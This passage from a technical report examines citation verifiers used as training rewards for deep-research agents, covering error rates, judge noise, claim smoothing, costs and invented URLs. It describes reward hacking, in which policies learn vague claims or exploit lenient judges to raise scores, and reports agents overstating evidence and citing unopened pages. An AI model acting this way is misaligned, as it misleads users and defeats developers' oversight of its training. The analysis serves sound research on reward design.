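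A safer arrangement uses the tags only to find the right pages. A separate model reads the whole report, including the untagged text, and splits it into claims. That model should stay fixed while the policy trains, because a splitter that learned from the same reward could raise the score by writing vaguer claims. The policy can still influence the claims through its own prose, because "many routes" is harder to refute than "14 routes". A developer could watch for this by having people split a sample of reports periodically during training and count how many dates, numbers and causal statements remain.

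## How often verifiers are wrong and what that does to training

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake when they check a claim against its source, and either one gives the claim the wrong reward. In a false accept, the verifier passes a claim that the source doesn't support. The history of Ostrey's bus depot might mention that the town centre has grown quieter, and a careless verifier could take this as support for a claim that traffic fell 8 percent. In a false reject, the verifier fails a claim that the source does support. If a council notice from February 2023 says fares end on "the first of next month", a verifier could miss that this means 1 March and reject a claim that gives that date.

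### Small entailment models and large language models

A small entailment model estimates the probability that a source text supports a claim. Two well-known examples are MiniCheck, trained on synthetic document-claim pairs, and Vectara's HHEM. Later models differ mainly in their training data. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes one of them, FactCG, as trained on examples that require several linked facts from a document.

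These models are cheap to run and normally return the same score every time, but they give no reasons, and a developer can't tell them how to treat a missing caveat. A large language model can follow such instructions, separate partial from full support and explain its verdict, but that verdict may change from one run to the next. It also costs about a hundred times as much, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026).

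The two kinds have begun to merge. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that such models hold the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, a public ranking of verifiers. At least three of the five have 27 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest MiniCheck.

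### From error rates to rewards

Let $p$ be the share of a report's claims that the sources really support, $a$ the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of supported claims that it rejects. If each accepted claim earns 1 and each rejected claim 0, the report's expected score is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a \;=\; a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of unsupported claims and rejects a fraction $b$ of supported ones. If a fraction $p$ of a policy's claims are supported, its expected score is $a + (1-a-b)p$, which rises with true support at a slope of $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a policy that raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 moves its score from 0.62 to 0.76, a gain of 0.14 instead of the 0.20 it would get from a perfect verifier.

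GRPO would undo this shrinkage, because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. The harm comes from random verifier errors, which can change how reports rank. Take two reports of forty claims each, one with 28 supported claims and the other with 32. Their expected scores are 0.69 and 0.76, but if the verifier's errors are independent, the worse report will score at least as high as the better one about one time in five. The policy still improves on average, but more slowly. If all eight reports in a group make the same claim and the verifier misjudges it every time, the error does no harm, because all eight scores shift equally and GRPO subtracts the shift.

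All of this assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the verifier accepts unsupported statements more often when they are vague, such as "traffic in the centre has eased noticeably", and the policy learns to write this way, raising $a$ to 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, the expected score rises from 0.62 to 0.74 without any gain in support. Raising support to 0.8 would increase the score only slightly more and would probably be much harder. A uniform error rate weakens learning, but this error rewards the policy for being vague. More training doesn't average it away, because the vague reports keep scoring higher than the others in their groups.

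### Scores on the public benchmarks

Leaderboards usually report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. In the notation above, this is $\tfrac12[(1-b)+(1-a)]$, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the slope of the reward.

LLM-AggreFact tests verifiers on 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, with human labels for whether a given document supports each claim. In mid-November 2026, the top six systems on its leaderboard averaged between 77.8 and 79.5 percent, equivalent to a slope of 0.56 to 0.59. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company that makes a fact-checking engine, combined three models and reached 79.51 percent, a statistical tie with the leader. Two of their three models, used alone, each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones, so a policy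 trained against either would get about one unsupported claim in three past the check.

Combining models helped only a little. The engine beat two of the models by about two points each, and its difference from the third, a stricter frontier model, was not significant. When the first two models both found support with high confidence, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims.

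The scores behind the averages also differ widely between datasets. The six leading systems scored between 87 and 91 percent on RAGTruth, the largest dataset, but between 64 and 68 percent on multi-sentence summaries of full-length news articles. On ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions, they scored about 60 percent, which corresponds to a slope of only 0.2.

Ding and colleagues found the same instability on AttributionBench, which gathers human judgements from four datasets on whether evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer. They measured AUROC, the probability that a verifier scores a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. A general entailment model scored 0.90 on short factual claims and 0.53 on long answers. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.91 on the same long answers. MiniCheck was steadier, at 0.88 and 0.85.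 Its AUROC was on average 0.044 below that of the best scorer for each dataset. This was the smallest gap among the eight scorers they compared, but others beat it on some datasets. Ding and colleagues therefore don't recommend any single scorer and advise testing a verifier on the kind of text it will judge. A developer who chose a verifier for its results on short claims could end up rewarding long reports almost at random.

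A prompted language model avoided that collapse. But when Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 examples, they agreed with each other much more than with the human labels. Two models can make the same mistakes, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that the first was right. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) similarly objects that a majority vote only averages the models' own thresholds, which doesn't establish where the threshold should be.

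### Verdicts on deep research reports

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on material closer to an agent's output. The researchers built one long report on 25 topics and altered about 60 percent of its sourced claims. The alterations included changing a date, swapping cause and effect, and citing a page on the wrong topic. One claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Eight language models judged 624 pairs of claims and citations. Only 18.4 percent of the citations supported their claims, according to the final labels, which a human reviewer checked.

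The judges rejected nearly all claims altered by plain negation and about 86 percent of even the most subtly altered ones. They were much more likely to reject a good citation than to accept an altered claim, with false-reject rates from 18 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Those two judges had similar F1 scores (0.67 and 0.65) but erred very differently. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14 percent of the bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B only 2 percent. Leung and colleagues warn that training against a strict judge may teach a model to hedge or cite less, whereas a model can exploit a lenient one.

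*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that a language model judged citations more leniently than researchers did. The two agreed on whether a claim had full support 69 percent of the time, and the model was more lenient in 85 percent of the disagreements. The model therefore judged about 26 percent of all claims fully supported when the researchers did not, while the reverse happened for about 5 percent. Much of the disagreement came from one system's unclear claims, and agreement rose to 75 percent without them.

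The difference probably comes from the kinds of errors involved. A planted mistake sharply contradicts its source, but an error in a real report tends to be a small unsupported addition to a sentence that otherwise matches its source. The researchers had instructions to require support for every aspect of a claim, so such additions would count as errors.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the results depend heavily on whether partial support counts as a pass. The paper tested clinical claims that models had backed with verbatim quotes, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. Of Claude Sonnet 5's cited claims, 35.9 percent had full support and 99.0 percent had at least partial support. For GPT-5-mini's own claims, the figures were 77.1 and 99.8 percent. Counting partial support as a pass would shrink the gap between the models from 41 points to less than one, and a reward that did so would provide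 almost no training signal because nearly every claim would pass.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested a more elaborate check, designed for systems in which several agents pass notes to each other. For each sentence, GPT-5-mini first looks for supporting passages in the material the writer received. If those passages don't fully support the sentence, the check labels it a hallucination. Otherwise, the check removes the passages that lacked citations and tests again, to see whether the writer relied on unsourced notes. Finally, it tests whether the sentence keeps enough of the citations from its supporting passages.

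Two graduate students each labelled the same 50 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The automated check matched the final human label for 76 percent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two students before arbitration. With only 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 86 percent. Because there were six possible labels, some mismatches, such as "uncited" for "insufficient citations", would not turn a pass into a failure.

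### When the experts' labels are wrong

These comparisons treat the human label as correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by asking specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in research reports on their own subjects. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause or a dropped qualifier, and the rest were narrow, well-sourced statements.

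The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden test claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored higher, since 120 of the 143 were false. Even if the specialists got all 23 true claims wrong, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

The team then changed the task from labelling to auditing. An AI agent checked each claim independently and gave its evidence when it disagreed with the current label. The expert compared the agent's case with the case for the current label, and revised the label if the agent's was stronger. Over three rounds, with a better agent each time, accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 percent. The experts still used their own judgment. In one analysis, they switched from a wrong answer to the agent's right one on 22.4 percent of the tests, kept a right answer despite the agent's wrong one on 13.3 percent, and gave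 up a right answer on 2.8 percent.

Label errors can make a verifier look worse than it is. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier, agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. After the team reviewed the disagreements, the verifier's estimated accuracy was 94.7 percent. Some of the poor results on ExpertQA may have a similar cause. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed how verifiers ranked.

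DeepFact's task is harder than a claim check because the verifier has to search the wider literature instead of reading the cited page. Its revised labels can still be used to compare several verifiers that search. The table shows their error rates beside those from the earlier tests. Some of the false-accept rates were calculated from published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Verifier | Test | False accepts ($a$) | False rejects ($b$) | Slope |
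|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two decision models | LLM-AggreFact | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Leung and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Leung and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| VeriScore, with GPT-4.1 | DeepFact | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| GPT-Researcher, with GPT-4.1 | DeepFact | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | DeepFact | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
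| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | DeepFact | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

VeriScore, the basis of Meta's reward, tends to reject a claim when the search snippets don't contain the evidence, though snippets are more likely to be enough for the ordinary questions Meta used. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team repurposed as a verifier, accepts nearly any claim on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval searches for documents, summarises them and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries omit. With GPT-4.1, this costs $1.16 per claim.

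### Scoring the same report several times

Collecting human labels after every change to a judge's prompt takes too long, so Chen and colleagues screen their judges with a faster test. It measures how much of the difference between reports' scores would remain if the judge scored them again.

They take a fixed set of questions with several responses to each, and run the same judge on every response several times. The variance among repeated scores for one response, averaged over all responses, is the judge noise $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. Next they draw a single score for each response, as in training, and measure the variance within each question's group. This second figure, $\sigma^2_{\text{single}}$, contains both the noise and the real differences in the judge's opinion of the responses. Subtracting the noise leaves the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

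$$\text{SNR}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{single}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}-1}$$

Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 when it grades the same Ostrey report repeatedly, and 0.05 when it grades different reports once each. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.75, so there is slightly more noise than signal. If the standard deviation across different reports were also 0.04, the ratio would be 0, and GRPO would be learning only from the judge's inconsistency.

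Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict which rewards would rise during training, and they used it to reject bad combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. They state that it doesn't establish agreement with experts. A judge that always prefers the longer report would pass easily, and so would one that accepts "traffic has eased noticeably" every time, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit. An entailment model that returns identical scores on every run has zero noise and an infinite ratio, however inaccurate it is. Even the evidence that the ratio predicts success is ambiguous, because a reward also rises when the policy learns to game it.

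*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's usefulness in training from its accuracy. It measures how often two responses in a group receive the same reward, and how often all of them do. A very accurate judge that gives only pass or fail can still produce many ties in GRPO.

### Training with a weaker judge

Shao and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by training DR Tulu with two different judges. In the main run, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics during training and GPT-4.1-mini judged both rubrics and citations. In the second, Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did all of these jobs. After 1,000 steps, the average score over four sets of long-form questions was 59.6 with the GPT models and 58.3 with Qwen3-8B. Both runs scored roughly four points or more above the model before reinforcement learning.

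This result is poor evidence about verifiers, though it is encouraging for anyone who can't afford a strong judge. The citation reward had a small weight, stopped after 650 steps and made little difference even with the stronger judge, so a less accurate judge could hardly have done much damage. The swap also changed the rubric writer, and most of the final scores measured the quality of answers rather than their citations. On the one benchmark where citations count heavily, the two runs scored 85.8 and 85.3.

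Other judge swaps support the same conclusion, with similar reservations. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so more of them hit the length limit. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.643, while one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts scored 0.594. But the classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the finished policies, which may have favoured the classifier's policy.

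Gains can also shrink under a different judge. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. One 4-billion-parameter model improved by 13.2 points according to the judge used in training, but by 9.2 according to each of two outside models. Most of the improvement was evidently real, though the model may have partly adapted to the training judge's scoring. No one has trained a deep research agent mainly on a claim check, varied only the verifier's error rate and then had people read the citations.

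### Claims that pass and still overstate

A verifier can miss a distortion even when it reads the cited page correctly. Suppose an Ostrey report concludes that free buses reduce car traffic and cites a study in which traffic fell. Another page in the report's source list found no such effect in towns without parking charges. A verifier that checks one citation at a time would find that the first page supports the sentence, at least in part, and would not read the second.

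*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a smoothed claim as one that draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. To measure smoothing, they extract a report's main conclusions and search all the cited documents twice for each one, once for supporting evidence and once for contradictions, limits and conditions. A judge then compares the claim with the results of both searches and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where a score of 3 or more indicates that the claim is materially misleading.

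The two searches can find opposing evidence in the same source. For example, one report favoured image generators that work token by token, citing the paper on a model called Emu3. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of an older rival, but Emu3 scored lower than the rival on an automatic test.

The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets in the study.

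| System | Claims scoring 3 or more (%) | Claims scoring 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with web search | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with web search | 28.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 35.3 |

DR Tulu's training included a citation reward, but most of its conclusions were still smoothed. The judge for that reward read only the snippets attached to each claim, so it could not penalise a conclusion that ignored the rest of the evidence. Systems with other training had the same problem, so the reward did not necessarily cause it.

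People disagree about the degree of smoothing. Two annotators who scored 73 claims gave the same score 58 percent of the time and came within one point 96 percent of the time. The automated judge matched the first annotator's score 56 percent of the time and came within one point 93 percent of the time. That annotator agreed on 62 percent of the claims the judge scored 3 or more, so the shares in the table may be too high, though the differences between systems are large.

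Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns: an agent may combine separate findings into a claim that nobody tested, extend a result beyond the conditions in which it held, or declare an open question settled. One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but its sources showed only that the technique reduced it. Splitting a report into small claims can hide the first pattern, just as it can hide an unsupported "because".

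This happens partly because agents cite pages they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19 percent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on search snippets, which seldom include a study's limitations. A verifier that receives only those snippets, or a truncated page, can't find the limitations either.

When the researchers gave both models the full text of their cited documents and told them to match each claim's strength to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. A training reward could target the same problem by giving the verifier every document the report cites and asking it for the strongest evidence against each main conclusion. This would take many more judge calls, but a report has far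 fewer main conclusions than claims. The systems in the study averaged about seven main conclusions per report.

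## What it costs to check long reports against full pages

Even an ordinary claim check makes the judge read far more text than the policy writes. Suppose GRPO samples eight reports on one question, and each report makes 40 claims and cites 12 pages of 10,000 tokens. If each claim cites one page, the judge has 320 claim-page pairs to check. The table compares four ways to check them, excluding the tokens for instructions, claims and verdicts.

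| Method | Calculation | Tokens of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full page for every claim | 320 × 10,000 | 3.2 million |
| Read each page once per report and check all its claims together | 8 × 12 × 10,000 | 0.96 million |
| Retrieve four 256-token passages for each claim | 320 × 4 × 256 | 0.33 million |
| Check each whole report against eight 512-token passages | 8 × 8 × 512 | 0.03 million |

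A run of 1,000 steps with 32 questions each would multiply these figures by 32,000. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, checking would cost about $10,200 with full pages, $3,100 with grouped claims and $1,000 with retrieved passages.

Grouping claims by page is the safest of these savings. The judge handles three or four claims per page on average, but it may confuse them if the batch grows much larger, so Chen and colleagues test different batch sizes for Thomson's judges. A claim that needs two pages, such as a comparison between Ostrey and Marle, needs its own call because grouping by page separates its evidence. A developer can get much of the same saving without batching by putting the page before the claim in the prompt. Many inference servers can store their processing of a repeated opening, so a second claim about the same page adds little work.

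Retrieving passages is riskier because the judge gets only a tenth of the page. If the program retrieves the line in the council notice that ends fares on "the first of next month", but not the date at the top of the notice, the judge can't confirm 1 March and rejects a correct claim. The judge can also accept an incorrect claim. A page may report that traffic fell by 8 percent and explain several paragraphs later that the main road was closed for repairs. The program can easily find the first passage because it shares many words with the claim, but it may miss the second.

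The last two rows of the table use the settings of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who ran VeriScore with four passages per claim and their own binary reward with eight passages per answer. Eight passages can't contain the evidence for 40 separate claims, so a reward that requires support would fail most of the report. Eight are enough for a reward that checks only for contradictions.

Thomson's judge reads the evidence in chunks and stops once it reaches a verdict. A supported claim takes little compute to check if the support comes early, while an unsupported claim may require reading the whole document. As the policy improves and more of its claims are supported, checking should take less compute. But a judge that stops at the first supporting chunk will miss any correction later in the document.

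### Waiting time and hardware

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check one answer, largely because it processes the sentences one after another. Meta's team cut this to under five seconds for the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by doing the same work in parallel. One batch of requests extracts the claims from all the sentences, the web searches run at the same time, and another batch verifies all the claims.

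This shortens the wait, but the models still have to run. To check facts, the team ran eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 H100 GPUs. Training the policy took another 32, and generating its answers took eight more, so checking facts occupied 44 percent of the GPUs.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) reduces the work by retrieving evidence in larger units and no longer handling each sentence separately. Average retrieval time fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds, and the time spent extracting and verifying claims fell from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds. The paper reports an overall speedup of 6.6 times, although the average total times give only 4.5. The whole-answer check of Chen, Asai and colleagues, which needs no list of claims, processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time, using a 32-billion-parameter judge on eight H100s.

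Thomson's developers set aside 32 GPUs for judges throughout reinforcement learning. For the small model, which trained with the factuality reward, this was 25 percent of the GPUs in the first stage and 15 percent in the second. The judges also scored qualities such as style and completeness, so the claim check used only part of the capacity of these GPUs. Chen and colleagues share one list of claims among the rewards and check claims in batches. They also give simple tasks to smaller models and reserve full reasoning for the hardest judgements. They use a stronger judge only when better prompts and rubrics still don't reliably separate good responses from bad ones.

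Judging can also overlap with other work. In Thomson's training, the policy writes new reports while judges score earlier ones and the trainer updates the model. The drawback is that the trainer may use a report written by a version of the policy up to five updates old.

*Dockerless* (2026) suggests that a slow verifier may add little to the total time when rollouts are long. Its verifier explores a code repository before scoring a coding agent's work, yet scoring took only 7.2 percent of the time per rollout because the agent itself took 2,308 seconds on average. Deep research agents also spend a long time on each task, but they produce many more separate claims to check. Shao and colleagues turned off their citation reward partly because it was slow. Their final run used 27,000 GPU-hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs, so a 10 percent slowdown would have added a week.

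Overloaded judges can bias the reward as well as delay it. When a judge times out, the report loses a score, and averaging the remaining scores may change its rank for reasons unrelated to its quality. Long reports with many citations need the most calls, so they are probably the most likely to lose a score. Chen and colleagues replace a missing score with the average for the other reports in the group. They shrink the group's update according to how much of the reward they filled in, and exclude any report that has no real scores.

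### Search fees and caches

A check that runs new searches also adds search fees. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates that a judge searching once per sample, at $35 per thousand searches, would cost $344,064 in fees over 300 steps of 32,768 samples each. The paper's alternative, a reward based on features inside a model, used about $3,818 of GPU time.

At the same search price, searching once for each of the 320 claims in the budget above would cost $11.20 per question. Reading every full page would cost 32 cents at the assumed token price. Checking claims against the tool log avoids the search fees because the policy has already retrieved the evidence.

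Thomson's checker sometimes needs documents that the policy never opened, so it uses a cache with three levels. Each worker keeps recent documents in memory, all workers share a larger store on disk, and an archive keeps that store for later runs. The policy's own document requests go through the same cache, so the checker doesn't have to fetch those pages again.

In a test run of 125 steps, the cache served 98.2 percent of 329,389 lookups, leaving about 46 calls per step to the document service. But the archive already held nearly everything the run needed, and it grew by only 0.41 percent. An agent working on the open web would probably get fewer cache hits, especially in its first run. A cache reduces only the fetching, and the judge still has to read the documents.

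### Cheaper judges

A smaller judge uses less compute for each token it reads. On LLM-AggreFact, the 9-billion-parameter version of a decision model called Nimble averages 77.8 percent, only slightly below the 27-billion-parameter version's 79.5 percent.

Both versions do worse on long documents, scoring 67.8 and 67.6 percent on full-length news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's engine, which combines two decision models with a frontier model, scores 76.5 percent on the same articles. The frontier model probably accounts for most of that gain, since their published averages imply that it scored only about two points below the engine when used alone on a sample of these articles.

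*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found a similar pattern in older models. On the news articles, Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 with 8 billion parameters and 77.7 with 405 billion. On REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps with short evidence passages, the scores were 86.0 and 92.2. A developer who chooses a small judge for its overall average could therefore greatly underestimate how much accuracy it loses on full pages.

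Several small judges can partly replace a large one. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 system by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines ten judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. On eight faithfulness benchmarks, it came within 2.9 points of a frontier judge at about 1/64 of the price.

Another option is a cascade, in which a cheap judge passes difficult claims to an expensive one. This saves money only if the cheap judge settles most claims itself. In Hobbs and Hinson's engine, which they tuned for accuracy, about four claims in five still went to the frontier model. They also describe Do Rosario and Atef's test of a cascade on 495 claims, in which the savings depended on how many claims went to the larger model, not on the cheap judge's confidence.

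Verifiers that investigate each claim are much more expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking the 320 claims budgeted for a single question would cost $371. *VeriHarness* (2026) also investigates claims over several turns, in professional documents where quality matters more than speed. It leaves turning its verdicts into a training reward to future work.

### Which text counts as the source

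The budget is based on the assumption that the judge should read the full page, but a cited source can exist in several versions. The version the judge reads affects both the cost and what a pass means.

| Evidence text | What a pass establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live page | A reader who follows the link now will find support | The page may have changed since the agent read it |
| Stored full text | The page supported the claim when the tool fetched it | It may include parts that the writer never saw |
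| Truncated text | The part shown to the writer supports the claim | It may omit a later caveat |
| Search snippet | The search result supports the claim | It often lacks context |
| Policy's own summary | The report agrees with the policy's notes | The policy can introduce errors into its own evidence |

Suppose the annual report of Ostrey's bus operator runs to 60 pages, and the agent's tool returns only the first five. Page 40 shows that Sunday trips doubled. If the agent states this from memory or as a guess, the claim will pass a check against the full report but fail one against the five pages the tool returned.

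Truncating a report can also let through a claim that the full text undermines. The first five pages give passenger totals of 3.2 million trips for one year and 4.1 million for the next, so a claim that bus use rose passes when checked against those pages alone. But a note on page 50 explains that only the second total includes school buses, so the increase may not be real.

For a training reward, it is usually better to check support against the text the agent saw, since checking against the full report would reward the lucky guess about Sunday trips. The note about school buses is a harder case. If the agent had no way to read further, penalizing it for missing the note teaches it little. If it could have opened more pages or searched within the report, the penalty might teach it to check how totals were calculated. A developer could therefore require support in the text the agent saw and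 search the full text only for contradictions.

Checking reports against the shorter text also takes fewer tokens than retrieving passages from full pages. The open tool that Zhang and colleagues gave their agents returns at most 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Reading 12 such texts once for each of eight reports takes 0.24 million tokens, and the judge sees everything that the tool returned to the writer.

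Thomson's checker compares claims with full documents, although the policy often writes from summaries. When a tool returns a long document, the policy condenses it. As the context fills up, placeholders replace older tool results, and the policy summarizes its earlier work. If a summary changes "may" to "will" and the report repeats the error, a check against the document can catch it, but a check against the summary would miss it. Chen and colleagues also use a separate reward for faithful summaries, which can correct such an error in the summary itself.

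Shao and colleagues check claims against the snippets that the policy retrieved, which is closer to what the writer saw. Their tool truncates long web pages during training, but in normal use a separate Qwen3-8B model summarizes them. A report can then agree with a summary that misrepresents the page, and checking the report against the stored summary would not reveal the error.

The choice of text can also distort comparisons between systems. On questions about genetic diseases, Shao and colleagues checked their own agent's citations against the cited snippets, but for systems that gave only web addresses, they downloaded the pages and checked against those. A full page offers more places to find support than a snippet, so the other systems may have had an easier test.

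### How much of each source the writer sees

A writer that sees too little of a source is also more likely to make claims the source doesn't support. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop. The model saw the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source and wrote cited briefs on 63 questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a machine-learning paper. In half of the runs, a search system chose the sources. In the other half, the model received the "gold" sources, which were the papers cited in the original paper.

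A small entailment model checked whether each cited source supported the claim it was cited for. The study's measure of "trustworthy coverage" is the resulting faithfulness score multiplied by the share of gold papers that the brief cited.

| Characters shown per source | Faithfulness, retrieved sources | Faithfulness, gold sources | Coverage, retrieved sources | Coverage, gold sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
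| 400 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.179 | 0.225 |
| 800 | 0.554 | 0.513 | 0.216 | 0.309 |
| 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.524 | 0.219 | 0.301 |
| 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.222 | 0.328 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 400 additional characters. With 1,500 characters, the model supported its claims about equally well from either set of sources. Coverage remained lower with retrieved sources because the search system had found fewer than half of the gold papers, and showing more of each source couldn't correct that. With retrieved sources, the longer excerpts increased the output by about 235 tokens and also made the input longer.

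Faithfulness scores from a second judge, HHEM, also rose, from 0.44 to 0.61 on retrieved sources and from 0.42 to 0.65 on gold ones. But the two judges agreed on only 75 percent of individual claims, and no human checked their verdicts. The faithfulness score also leaves out uncited sentences, which made up more than half of the text in every setting.

The model always saw the beginning of each source, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more text from the benefit of reading past the abstract. The longest excerpt was only about 375 tokens, so the results don't show what happens with full pages. Chaganti cites earlier work in which more source text made citations worse, and a 2026 study by Xia in which small models were worse at finding the same evidence in long inputs than in short ones. If verifiers have the same difficulty, giving a small judge well-chosen passages instead of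 full pages could make it more accurate as well as cheaper to run.

A claim-check reward penalises the policy for limits that its tools impose. If all eight reports in a group are written from the same short excerpts, GRPO cancels out any loss of reward they share. The remaining differences may favour reports that keep to general statements from the opening of each source. Showing the policy more of each source before training would give it a better way to earn the reward.

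Chaganti also tried correcting briefs after the model wrote them, in a test with short briefs and short excerpts. Removing unsupported claims raised faithfulness from 0.437 to 0.689, but the share of gold papers cited fell from 0.385 to 0.267. Rewriting weak claims or attaching different citations had similar effects. Coverage rose only from 0.168 to between 0.184 and 0.197, because the corrected briefs cited fewer gold papers.

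## Citations to pages the agent never retrieved

A verifier can't judge a citation without a page to read. The Ostrey report cites P9 for its survey result, but the last page in the tool log is P4. If an agent cites web addresses instead of short identifiers, a citation that matches no retrieved page can have several explanations.

| What the agent cited | Tool log | Link today |
|---|---|---|
| An invented address | No entry | Usually fails |
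| A real page that has since gone offline | Stored text, if the agent fetched it in time | Fails |
| A real page the agent never opened or found in a search | No entry | Works |
| A page the agent saw only in search results | Title and snippet | Works |

A program can't reliably identify invented addresses by only following links or only searching the log. A real page that has gone offline also fails to load, and a real address that the model reproduced from its training data is also missing from the log.

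For a training reward, searching the log of retrieved pages is usually a better test than checking whether the link works. An agent that cites a page from memory hasn't read it during the task, so the citation is a guess even if the page exists. If the agent read a council notice on Monday and the council took it down on Tuesday, the log would still contain the text, but a link test would penalise the agent for a removal it couldn't have foreseen.

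The log check should count only successful fetches. When a fetch fails, the tool may still record the address with an error message. If the program counts that as an entry, an agent can make an invented address look genuine by trying to open it.

Pages that appear only in search results are harder to classify. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), an audit of agents that look for scientific papers, distinguishes "exposure", when the right paper appears in the search results, from "inspection", when the agent searches inside it. Zhang and colleagues accept both search snippets and opened pages as evidence. This is reasonable for a simple fact, since a snippet with both of Ostrey's passenger totals supports claim 2 as well as the full annual report does. Relying on a snippet is riskier for a conclusion, because the snippet may omit a qualification.

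### How common invented and dead links are

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 URLs from answers that ten commercial models and agents gave to DeepResearch Bench questions in 2025.

Their program requests each address. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the program looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the address counts as stale, because the page once existed. Otherwise, it counts as invented. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of addresses didn't resolve, and 3 to 13 percent counted as invented. The table shows six of the ten systems.

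| System | Addresses | Not resolving (%) | Invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

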